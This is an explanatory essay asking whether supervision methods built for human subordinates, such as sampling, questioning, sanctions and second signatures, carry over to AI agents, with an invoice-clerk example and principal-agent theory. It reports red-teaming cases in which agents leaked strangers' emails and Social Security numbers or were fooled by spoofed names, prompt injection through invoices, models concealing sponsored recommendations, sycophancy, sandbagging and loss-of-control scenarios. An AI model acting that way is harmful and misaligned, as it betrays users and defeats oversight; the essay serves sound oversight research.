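# Do oversight methods designed for human subordinates work on AI agents?

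## How people supervise subordinates, and what an AI agent is

Oversight consists of the instructions, limits, checks and corrections a supervisor uses to keep delegated work acceptable. Economists, lawyers and management writers have long studied how people oversee other people. Companies now also delegate work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025 to order groceries and book flights through a web browser (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described substantial progress on agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight. Many organisations supervise these agents much as they supervise staff. Whether this works depends on how much of ordinary supervision relies on facts about people.

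### A clerk who approves invoices

Suppose a finance manager at a wholesale firm doesn't have time to approve the 400 supplier invoices it gets each month, so she gives the job to a junior clerk. The clerk compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and approves payment if the three agree. He may approve up to $5,000 alone.

Her supervision starts with selection, before he does any work. She reads his CV, calls a former employer and tests him on ten sample invoices, two of them false. The candidate knows more about his abilities than she does, and the test helps only if he works on the job roughly as he did on the test.

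Next the manager tells the clerk what to do. *Management as AI superpower*, an essay by a business school professor on One Useful Thing, finds that good delegation documents in every field contain much the same things: the purpose, the limits of the delegated authority, what "done" looks like, which outputs the manager needs along the way, and what to check before reporting back. Even a good document leaves gaps, and hers doesn't cover a supplier writing to say that its bank account has changed. A sensible clerk telephones the supplier on the old number, because he knows that fraudsters send such letters and that the point of the job is to pay the right people. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that computer science and the law both recognise this problem of under-specification. Kolt takes the legal answer from the standard restatement of American agency law, under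 which anyone acting for someone else must reasonably infer what that person wants and must sometimes go back and ask. Instructions therefore depend on understanding that the manager and clerk already share.

When an approval looks odd, the supervisor asks the clerk about it. Asking takes little effort, and she does it constantly. It works if the clerk remembers what he did, knows why he did it, and either tells the truth or lies badly enough for her to notice.

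She also inspects the clerk's work by pulling 20 of the 400 files each month and repeating the comparison herself. If he gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong, or eight a month, her sample will contain none of the eight in about two months out of three. So she relies less on catching particular errors than on inferring the quality of the other 380 files from the 20 she checks. That inference fails if the clerk takes more care over files he expects her to check.

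One month the supervisor finds in her sample a delivery that the supplier billed twice under different invoice numbers. She shows the clerk and expects him to remember it in the spring and to recognise the same trick when a supplier tries it with a credit note. Correction of this kind depends on memory and some ability to generalise.

The supervisor can back up the conversation with rewards and sanctions, such as a raise, a warning, dismissal or, in a bad case, a call to the police. These influence the clerk because he wants things that she can give or take away, and because he thinks she might find out if he does something wrong.

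Escalation means referring a decision to someone with more authority. A clerk told to escalate every invoice over $5,000 only has to check the amount. Escalating "anything that looks wrong" is harder, because he has to notice his own doubt and prefer interrupting a busy manager to guessing.

The firm requires a second signature from a colleague in another department for its largest payments. Such rules fit Fama and Jensen's (1983) general hypothesis that organisations control delegation by separating the people who ratify and monitor decisions from those who initiate and carry them out. How much the second signature helps depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. If each misses one false invoice in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If they learned the job from the same person and have the same blind spots, the share that gets past both can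 stay close to one in ten.

### What delegation costs

Economists call the supervisor the principal and the subordinate the agent, a usage decades older than AI agents. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard definition of an agency relationship, which is a contract under which one or more persons engage another person to perform some service on their behalf and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. If both sides pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's. The clerk, for example, may want to go home at five, or to buy packaging from a cousin who sells it.

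Diverging interests would do little harm if the manager could see everything. Kolt distinguishes two kinds of hidden information. Before hiring, the candidate knows how competent he is but the employer doesn't, which leads to what economists call adverse selection. After hiring, the employer struggles to tell whether he has done the work well, which creates a temptation known as moral hazard. Both problems get worse as the task becomes more complex, and they are worst when the employer couldn't do the task herself.

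Jensen and Meckling sort the consequences into three costs, and define agency costs as their sum.

The principal bears monitoring costs, which Jensen and Meckling define to include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The manager's monthly sample counts, and so does the $5,000 limit, which takes up her time on every large invoice.

Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that she will get compensation if he does. The clerk might declare his family's business interests and contribute to an insurance policy that repays the firm for theft.

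Residual loss is the money value of whatever divergence remains after sensible monitoring and bonding. Examples are a double billing that nobody caught and an early-payment discount that lapsed because the clerk left the dull invoices until Friday.

A manager would be mistaken to try to eliminate the residual loss. Suppose bad payments cost the firm $1,000 a month when nobody checks, and four hours of checking, at $60 an hour, cut this to $300. Leaving bonding aside, the total falls from $1,000 to $540. If four more hours save only another $100, the total rises to $680, so she should have stopped after the first four. Good supervision of people has always left some errors in place, so the fact that an AI agent makes some errors doesn't by itself show that it is supervised worse than a clerk.

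Jensen and Meckling add that agency costs arise at every level of an organisation. The finance manager is also someone's agent, and she may skimp on her checking.

### Who decides in practice

The manager can overrule any approval the clerk makes, but she may not control the approvals. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information.

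In the model a subordinate looks into a set of possible projects and recommends one. With probability *e* he learns what each would yield; otherwise he learns nothing. The superior makes her own inquiries and learns the same with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises ever more steeply the surer she wants to be. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best and earns *B*. If only he is informed, she does best to accept his proposal, because she might otherwise pick something worse. His favourite gives her on average a fraction *α* of *B*, where *α* measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

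*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term, (1 − *E*)·*e*, is the probability that the manager rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. If the manager informs herself about one case in ten and the clerk about nine in ten, he decides 81 per cent of cases, even though she holds all the formal authority. If she informs herself about half, his share drops to 45 per cent. According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors are pushed towards rubber-stamping by overload, a wide span of control (the number of subordinates one supervisor oversees) and decisions that cannot wait. An agent that processes invoices in seconds, all day, creates the conditions for all three.

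Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal for AI. Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as fixed but remark that a principal could raise it through recruitment, training, career prospects and rules. They also assume that some projects would hurt the subordinate badly, so when he has learned nothing, he prefers to say so and recommend doing nothing. He admits his ignorance because he has a stake in the outcome, and an AI system with no such stake would need some other reason to do so.

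### How an AI agent is built and run

Suppose the manager replaces the clerk with an AI agent. She buys it from a software company, which built it on a language model from an AI developer such as Anthropic. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a typical agent as a language model combined with tools, memory and a planning loop.

The language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists the sources of this text as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Such text covers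 bookkeeping, invoice fraud and office manners at length, but it does not normally cover the habits of one wholesale firm.

In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained on people's judgements, or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. The "reward" is a score that the training program computes, not something the model can keep or spend. Training strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, which is not always what the developer wanted. For example, if graders give higher scores to confident answers, the model becomes more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

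The developer also uses this stage to instil general values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) distinguishes three levels of control over the result. The vendor sets the model's values in training, the organisation that deploys it configures prompts and workflows, and the user phrases requests and judges the answers. The finance manager can act only on the last two levels. Park calls this stacked delegation, and argues that a system which proposes options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, even where managers still give formal approval. A clerk also arrives with values that somebody else formed, but his manager can change his pay, duties and prospects.

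Once in use, the agent runs in a loop. The model receives a text containing the software company's standing instructions, which the manager may never see, her own instructions and the invoice. It writes a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a purchase order. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it approves, rejects or refers the invoice. Instructions and data all arrive in the same text, and Cheong and colleagues point out that the model has no secure way to verify who its legitimate user is, so it can treat a sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice as an instruction.

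Current models usually write a chain of thought, text in which they work through the problem, before they answer or act. This may give supervisors a great advantage, since they can't read a human subordinate's thoughts, but experiments are needed to establish how far the text shows what produced the model's decision.

An AI agent's weights usually don't change during a session. What carries over to the next session is text, either notes that the surrounding software saves and feeds back in or new lines in the standing instructions. If nobody saves the lesson about double billing, the next session starts without it. The developer can also replace the model with a new version, and identical copies may be approving invoices at a thousand other firms.

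Jensen and Meckling's costs apply only partly to this agent. The manager still pays for monitoring and bears a residual loss. Bonding has no obvious counterpart, since the agent owns nothing to pledge, although its vendor could offer a guarantee. The source of the loss may also differ. Kolt argues that with people the problem is motivation, while an AI agent often fails because it lacks the competence for a task unlike those in its training. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) replaces the economists' assumption of rival interests with dispositions that have drifted from what the principal set out.

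### The assumptions in question

The manager can test, instruct, question and correct the agent as she did the clerk, and it will reply politely. But each step works as supervision only if a further condition holds. The useful comparison is with real clerks, who also forget, flatter and cover things up.

1. When the supervisor asks an agent what it did and why, the answer is accurate.
2. A correction lasts, and carries over to similar cases.
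3. The prospect of reward or punishment restrains the agent.
4. The agent can tell when it is unsure, and then it stops and asks.
5. Tests and conversations bring out its real ability and its real opinion. Sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability, would defeat the tests. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, would spoil the conversations.
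6. A second reviewer catches what the first missed, even when the work is beyond the reviewer's own skill. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a supervisor judge work that exceeds what the supervisor could do or check unaided.
7. The human supervisor goes on checking after months in which nothing went wrong.

One Useful Thing argues that people who can explain what they need, give effective feedback and design evaluations of work already have the skills to manage AI agents. But Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot fill the role of a human agent, because a human agent's legal duties presuppose judgement and self-protective motives that these systems lack. Baum and colleagues recommend that supervisors rely mainly on limits written before the agent starts and on inspection afterwards, because a conversation is not guaranteed to change an agent's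 underlying dispositions.

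## The case for managing agents like staff

The most optimistic view is that the finance manager already knows how to supervise an agent. Ethan Mollick, the professor who writes One Useful Thing, argued in January 2026 that ordinary management skills carry over to agents. OpenAI (2026) took a similar view when it launched Frontier, a platform for building and running agents inside companies. It said it had started from how companies take on people. They train new staff, teach them how the firm works, give them feedback and limit what they can access, and OpenAI said that "AI coworkers need the same things."

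### Does the skill carry over?

Mollick's own evidence is a class he taught at the University of Pennsylvania, in which students had four days to create a startup. Most were executive MBA students with jobs as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had ever written code. They built prototypes with two coding agents, Claude Code and Google Antigravity, and used chatbots for market research, pitches and financial models. Most of the prototypes had a core feature that worked. Mollick, who has taught entrepreneurship for about 15 years, estimates that the students got about ten times further towards a real company than earlier classes did in a semester. He attributes this to their practice in scoping problems, defining deliverables and noticing when a financial model or a medical report was wrong.

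This is an anecdote with no comparison group, and Mollick judged the results himself. Students who had never managed anyone might have done just as well with the same tools.

An experiment by Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, gives better support. In it, 249 leaders solved puzzles in which each team member held clues that the others lacked. Every leader worked with six randomly assigned human teams and, separately, with teams of AI agents. Leaders who did well with people also did well with agents, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error. The corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers controlled for each leader's own puzzle skill, intelligence and typing speed. In both settings, the better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. A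 positive tone was associated with better results in human teams, but not reliably in AI teams.

So the skill of drawing information out of a team seems to transfer. But leaders in this experiment had no finished work to check, and nobody had a motive to mislead them.

### What delegation saves

Mollick also offers a way to calculate when delegating to an agent is worthwhile. Let *H* be the time the task would take the manager herself, *p* the probability that the agent's output meets her standard, and *A* the time she spends writing the request, waiting and checking. If the output fails, she does the whole task herself. On average she saves

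*H* − *A* − (1 − *p*)·*H* = *p·H* − *A*,

so delegation pays when *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. If a task takes her an hour and checking takes half an hour, the agent has to succeed more than half the time just to break even.

Mollick's figures come from OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations supplied the tasks, and other experts compared AI output with a professional's, both unlabelled. Mollick puts the average task at seven hours and the checking at one hour, and reports that GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the professional 72 per cent of the time. If a person redoes the task the other 28 per cent of the time, the average saving is 7 − 1 − 0.28 × 7, or about four hours.

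Mollick reports three hours. About an hour of prompting and waiting per task would explain the difference, and he does mention that prompts take time to write. The exact averages in Patwardhan and colleagues also give about three hours, even without prompting time. They are 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review, and 0.72 × 404 − 109 is 182 minutes.

The time saved falls quickly if the agent fails more often or its work takes longer to check. On a seven-hour task, each extra hour of checking reduces the saving by an hour, and each rise of ten percentage points in the failure rate reduces it by 42 minutes. The table shows the hours saved for such a task.

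| Success rate | 1 hour of prompting and checking | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 72% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

GPT-5, an earlier model, beat the professional outright in 39 per cent of comparisons. If only those wins count as successes, using it would have saved 44 minutes out of 404. Better models reduce the time lost to failures, which leaves checking as the limit on speed. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect, instant agent would make these experts only about 3.7 times faster if they still reviewed every output at the same pace.

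Mollick recommends managing agents better, since clear instructions raise *p* and easily checked work lowers *A*. The benchmark results support him on instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. When they told it to inspect its files before handing them in, it did so in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15, and its win rate rose by five points. A new clerk would probably also do better with a fuller brief and a checklist.

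The calculation understates the time saved in one respect, because it treats a failed draft as worthless. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing outputs as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If the manager could repair every failure in a few minutes, she would save nearly six hours instead of four.

The more serious problem is that the calculation also assumes she recognises every failure. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. Lijo calculates that the tool saved time overall only if someone could later correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants were professionals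 doing what looked like ordinary consulting work, so experience in a field doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will catch a plausible mistake. Some mistakes also do far more harm than the loss of 47 minutes. Experts classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for instance because the output recommended fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out such harm.

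### What Google DeepMind borrows from organisation theory

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding what to delegate, to whom, with how much authority and under what checks. The three Google DeepMind researchers draw on theories of why managers do what they do, whereas Mollick draws on the practices themselves. Their framework, which they do not test, covers both people and AI agents, whether they are delegating the work or receiving it.

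How closely to supervise an agent depends largely on the task's verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, and its reversibility, or how far its effects can be undone. In the invoice job, matching an invoice to an order and a delivery note is easy to verify, but a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover. The manager could therefore let the agent match invoices and draft payments alone but require a person's approval before money leaves the account. If a task is too subjective or takes too much work to verify, Tomašev and colleagues would keep splitting it until someone can check each piece.

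This follows contingency theory, the view in organisation studies that the best structure depends on circumstances. Fixed checkpoints suit steady, predictable work, while in uncertain work people should step in when something unexpected happens. Tomašev and colleagues accept that, for high-consequence tasks, monitoring an agent properly may cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

They also borrow trust calibration, which means trusting a worker as much as his ability warrants. A firm does this when it raises a clerk's approval limit after a good year, and the framework would likewise start an unproven agent with spending caps and compulsory review. But they warn that AI models tend to be overconfident, that a model's explanations may be too unreliable to base trust on, and that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. By the formula Lijo uses, a supervisor needs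 about 300 checked outputs in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task, to be 95 per cent confident that an agent errs less than once in a hundred. She has reason to restart the count if the vendor replaces the model.

The zone of indifference needs more alteration than any other idea borrowed from management. It is the range of instructions that subordinates carry out without thinking critically about them, once they have accepted someone's authority. A clerk doesn't ask why the firm buys its cardboard from one supplier rather than another, but he would hesitate if his manager told him to pay her brother without an invoice. Organisations need this zone because nobody could run a firm in which staff debated every request.

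Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and standing instructions fix the zone of requests that current AI systems carry out without question, so a model complies with anything that doesn't break a hard rule. This becomes dangerous when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose a manager asks for a backlog of invoices to be cleared by Friday. The first agent tells a second to hurry the small invoices through, and the second tells a third to skip the delivery notes. Each request seems permissible, but by the end nobody is checking whether the goods arrived. The researchers want developers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a permitted request is doubtful in its context, and then challenge it or ask a person. They expect sycophancy to work against this, much as junior staff keep quiet under a steep authority gradient, where there is a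 large gap in experience and rank.

They add that human overseers also have a zone of indifference, and may come to accept an agent's decisions without scrutiny. Friction could help here too, but people who get too many requests for confirmation would learn to approve them automatically, so the framework would reserve interruptions for uncertain or critical cases.

### Organisations that don't rely on good character

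Firms separate duties, audit accounts and require second signatures because some employees are careless, deceitful or self-interested. AI agents may have the same faults, but if these methods never depended on good character, an agent's lack of it is no reason for them to fail.

Spinellis (2026), in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, thinks managers should judge delegation to an AI agent as they would delegation to a person, by the task, the controls and who remains accountable. The paper uses the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995 as an example. Nick Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and unclear reporting lines left nobody responsible for supervising him. The inquiry blamed management's failure to understand the activity, separate the duties and act on warnings, rather than delegation itself.

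Software can enforce some of these rules more strictly than a firm can. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, points out that a human reviewer may look at documents they were told to ignore, whereas an agent without access to a file cannot open it. Waites built a system in which one agent writes, a second checks the draft against its sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent rejected 52 per cent of the documents it reviewed because it judged that they contained at least one unsupported claim. Waites did not have experts confirm these verdicts, so it is unclear how often they were correct. Waites also did not compare the system with a single agent.

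Dividing the work can also remove a safeguard. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes simulated consultancy projects in which single agents always reasoned explicitly about the ethics of the job. When a manager agent split up the same job, sub-agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but the others ignored the concerns and then left the agents who had raised them off later messages. Large companies can fail in the same way, so if agents reproduce the strengths of human organisations, they may reproduce such failures too.

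It is also less clear than it was that people need to design these arrangements. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Mollick wrote in October that he had been wrong to expect that humans would have to manage agents by deciding how to delegate work among them and organise them. AI systems can learn to do this too. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), published at the end of November, he relays executives' accounts of teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the companies around them struggle to coordinate the results. If he is right, the human manager's remaining tasks are to decide what she wants and judge what she gets.

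### The half of supervision that instructions leave out

Supervision depends on the subordinate as well as on good instructions. A clerk remembers last month's correction, worries about his job, and comes to the manager when a letter looks odd. Spinellis, who defends delegating work to agents, concedes that they lack much of this. An agent doesn't normally keep dependable memories of past work or become committed to the firm, and it will often carry out a formally correct instruction that any employee would recognize as absurd. People have learned to spot evasion and inexperience in one another, but they have had little practice spotting fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. An agent's speed can also turn one misunderstanding into thousands of identical errors.

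Spinellis replies that good managers already fit their controls to the worker and the task. For agents, that means using tests, restricted access, spending limits, audit trails and easily reversed actions, and delegating only work that a competent person can check. This is convincing for invoice matching, where the manager can compare the three documents herself and needs no explanation from the agent. It helps much less with work that nobody in the firm can assess. He would not delegate such work to an agent if it is important, yet firms regularly give it to lawyers and engineers, relying on their licences, reputations and willingness to admit doubt. Tighter controls also use up the time that delegation was meant to save. At a 72 per cent success rate, delegating Mollick's seven-hour task saves no time once prompting and checking take five hours.

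## The case that agents cannot fill a subordinate's role

Spinellis would let a manager hand work to an AI agent whenever the controls fit the task. Cheong and colleagues are more concerned with work that the supervisor doesn't watch. A client doesn't follow every step her lawyer takes. She trusts him because the law makes him put her interests first and lets her sue if he doesn't. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents invite the same trust but can't fulfil the duties that justify it.

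According to Kolt, the apparent consensus is that a computer program can't be an agent under American common law, which treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. It is harder to say whether AI agents also fail to fill a subordinate's role in practice, and whether this matters to a supervisor who has other ways to control them.

### Who controls the agent

Agency law breaks each arrangement into links between one principal and one agent, even though real cases often involve companies and sub-agents. The invoice clerk, for example, works for the wholesaler. If an AI agent replaces him, its behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts the model, the software company that built the program around it, and the finance manager who writes the prompt. She can't see or change most of what the others have set, and she may have a contract with only one of them.

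Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI provider can directly alter an agent's reasoning while it works, by retraining the model or filtering its output, and that the manager may never find out. They contrast this with a human clerk, whom outsiders can persuade or pay but whose reasoning they can't directly alter.

### The four duties

The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act solely in the principal's interest. It presupposes that nobody else has a prior claim on the agent and that the agent knows who the principal is. Cheong and colleagues think AI agents meet neither condition. Providers build their own interests into training and standing instructions, and an AI agent can't reliably tell its user's words from a stranger's.

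The duty of disclosure requires an agent to tell the principal what she would want to know about the work. To do so, the agent must know what he has done, how he decided and how sure he is. Cheong and colleagues doubt that AI agents can report any of these reliably. AI agents also struggle to estimate what a job will cost. In an experiment that Cheong and colleagues cite, a model's use of tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for, varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task. Leading models also underestimated their own token use. Human builders give bad estimates too, but a customer can hold them to a quote.

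The duty of care requires the competence and diligence of a reasonable agent in the same position. For lawyers and surgeons, licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers have established what that means. AI benchmarks rank models, but a court can't use them to determine which mistakes a careful agent would avoid. Cheong and colleagues add that agents are inconsistent, citing a test of 14 leading agents in which 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought similar gains in reliability from one run to the next. The lack of a professional standard matters less to the finance manager than to a court, though. Junior clerks aren't licensed either, and she can decide what error rate to accept.

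Obedience means following lawful instructions within the authority granted, refusing unlawful ones and telling the principal about the refusal. The agent must therefore be able to carry out a clear instruction, recognise an unlawful one and check who gave an instruction. Cheong and colleagues cite tests in which models miss more of the user's constraints as the constraints increase in number or the conversation gets longer. They also cite cheap ways to get round a model's safety training.

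Some of these failures may not last. The evidence on reliability and missed instructions comes from particular models, and Cheong and colleagues accept that it may change within a year. A more capable model could do much better on care and obedience. But greater ability wouldn't change who trains the agent or writes its standing instructions, so the loyalty problem is more likely to persist.

### Hidden instructions and strangers' messages

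A property broker who steers clients towards homes that pay him a higher commission breaches his duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues see the same problem in Wu and colleagues' test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models concealed the sponsorship, and even promoted payday loans when their standing instructions told them to. They did this by leaving out information and framing the choice, without explicitly lying. If the software company behind the invoice agent took a commission from a payment service, it could instruct the agent to recommend that service to the finance manager, who would see sensible reasons for the choice and no sign of the instruction.

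A provider can also interfere more crudely. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The provider's service repeatedly cut off the answer and reported only an "unknown error". A user could not have told this from a technical fault.

Not every hidden instruction harms the user, and Cheong and colleagues don't want undivided loyalty. An agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve one user could help that user commit crimes. A human employee isn't obliged to follow illegal orders either. But the manager can't see the provider's safety rules or its commercial instructions, and both may reach the agent in the same way.

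The other loyalty problem is that agents can obey outsiders. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, chat channels and wide control of their own computers, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher told an agent belonging to someone else that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned the sender, subject and ID number of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and later the full text of nine.

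The Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records that Cheong and colleagues say were in the 124 emails came from a separate test with another agent. That agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole email. It seems to have detected the risk only when the request was obviously sensitive.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for ways to make agents fail, so their cases don't show how often agents fail in normal use. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and they resisted some of the attacks. In at least one case, the owner kept control. An agent spent over an hour promising an aggrieved researcher that it would leave a chat server, but it stayed after its owner said the server belonged to the agent.

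These agents resemble a deceived employee more than a bribed one, who knowingly betrays the firm for money. The agents had nothing to gain. They were more like an honest clerk who sends a payment after getting an urgent email from someone posing as the chief executive. Firms lose money this way even when their staff are loyal, so they protect themselves with rules, such as calling the supplier back on the number already on file. The finance manager can impose the same rule on an AI agent.

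A deceived clerk, however, is usually harder to fool the next time. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent that spots an attacker in one session may trust the same attacker in the next, because the warning signs don't carry over. Shapira and colleagues saw something similar when a researcher changed a display name to match an owner's. The agent detected the trick in their existing channel, but gave the researcher administrative access when the same name appeared in a new private channel. Ordinary software could check a sender's identity before the model reads the message, but that would not help with an instruction hidden in a genuine supplier's invoice.

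### What Kolt keeps from law and economics

Kolt draws on the same body of law, but mainly to understand the problem. He considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction doesn't specify which products the agent may sell, how it may advertise them or what risks it may take. Human agents face such gaps all the time, and the duty of loyalty requires them to fill the gaps in the principal's interest. Without that duty, the principal would have to write a rule for every opportunity an agent has to take advantage of her. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected both loyalty and the people on the other side of the transaction.

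Agency law also offers guidance when one AI agent creates others. A human agent generally can't appoint a sub-agent unless he reasonably believes the principal consents, or an emergency prevents him from asking. Kolt asks whether an AI agent should need similar permission, and whether a sub-agent should report to the agent that created it or to the human at the top.

He is less hopeful about the usual remedies. Pay and penalties depend on self-interest, which AI agents may not have. Monitoring is expensive when an agent works faster than anyone can follow, and people have difficulty checking a system built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults, and finding a problem doesn't prevent it. A firm can end the relationship by shutting the agent down, but this may be costly if the business has come to depend on it.

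But Kolt also identifies ways agents are easier to supervise than people. Developers can make an agent record its actions in detail. Researchers can also run experiments they couldn't run on employees, such as building deliberately deceptive agents to see whether safeguards catch them. The finance manager would therefore have far more evidence about an AI agent than about her clerk, but she would struggle to find time to examine it.

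### Do economists' models apply?

A related dispute concerns what economic models of delegation imply about much more capable AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured targets at the expense of what people really want, and that some would seek influence until humans lost control. Hanson replied that this doesn't fit the large literature on agency problems. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when the agent can hide more or when results depend more on luck, but they haven't found that it gets harder just because the agent is smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses for the principal. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king, who isn't obviously worse off with more capable ministers. He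 thought those who believe AI is different should have to show why.

In an online debate in 2020, critics argued that the models say little about such dangers, for several reasons:

- Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Many AI accident scenarios begin with an action that nobody foresaw, so the models rule these out from the start.
- Models rarely include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. A long search turned up only two papers.
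- Results change a great deal with small changes in assumptions, and most models assume that courts can enforce contracts.
- Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large losses on each task. AI systems could accumulate influence through ordinary gains and do the damage later, outside any delegated task.

Hanson answered that human principals also fail to foresee what their agents might do. If this made the existing models badly wrong, economists would have had good reason to build better ones, and he invited his critics to do so. The critics had consulted economists who thought such models would teach them little, because the conclusions would follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. Another participant defended the models on enforcement, arguing that an AI's "contract" can stand for the goals its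 designers build in, so it may not need a court.

The critics have the stronger argument about reassurance, because a model that assumes the supervisor knows all of the agent's options can't show that she is safe when she doesn't know them all. But they accepted that extended models could help estimate how much AI agents might gain at their principals' expense. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and recommends this branch of economics for studying agents that secretly pursue their own goals. It argues that AI researchers have recently coined new terms for some behaviour that economists had already defined.

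### Failing a duty is not failing every check

Even if Cheong and colleagues are right about all four duties, some methods of supervision may still work. Legal duties matter most when the principal can't watch the agent. Kolt cites legal scholars who describe these duties as replacing supervision in advance with the threat of liability afterwards. When the finance manager can check the work herself, as with invoice matching, she doesn't need a loyal agent. If the bank's software blocks payments over $5,000, the limit holds whether or not the agent is loyal.

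The argument is stronger when a supervisor can't easily redo the agent's judgement. If the agent negotiates with suppliers or recommends a payment service, the supervisor may never learn that a better deal was available.

An agent that cannot owe anyone a legal duty can still be tested on whether it behaves as a duty would require. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does this for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, by turning five duties into events that a program can find in a log. For example, an agent breaches loyalty if it commits its user to terms worse than the user's limit, and breaches confidentiality if it reveals that limit to the other side. To succeed, an agent must reach a deal when an acceptable one exists, walk away when none does, and avoid breaches of loyalty, authority and confidentiality.

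Such tests cover only the breaches that somebody thought to define. A legal duty also covers situations nobody anticipated, because it requires the person to use judgement. Cheong and colleagues argue that with AI agents, a standard for judging conduct becomes a specification that someone has to write in advance. This is their strongest point against treating an agent as an ordinary employee, and it applies most to open-ended work.

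Cheong and colleagues also base their analysis of the duties on one legal tradition, American agency law, although they cite European rules as models for some of their remedies. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that arguments built on common-law agency leave out civil, religious and customary law.

### What they propose instead

Cheong and colleagues want the law to divide responsibility among the companies that build and run an agent, as American law already does among investment advisers, brokers and custodians. They suggest making companies liable for some harms without proof of fault, and say a company that controls the evidence might have to show that it was not to blame. They also want records of who shaped the agent's behaviour at each stage, and of when a provider's rules overrode the user's goals. With such records, the finance manager could discover that the agent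 made its recommendation because of a commission.

Until then, they think companies should tell customers plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put the client's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) instead proposes holding conversational agents to a standard like the one that binds lawyers and doctors, and having developers design agents to meet it. The two proposals are compatible if the warning is temporary, but a company might prefer to keep the warning and never meet the standard.

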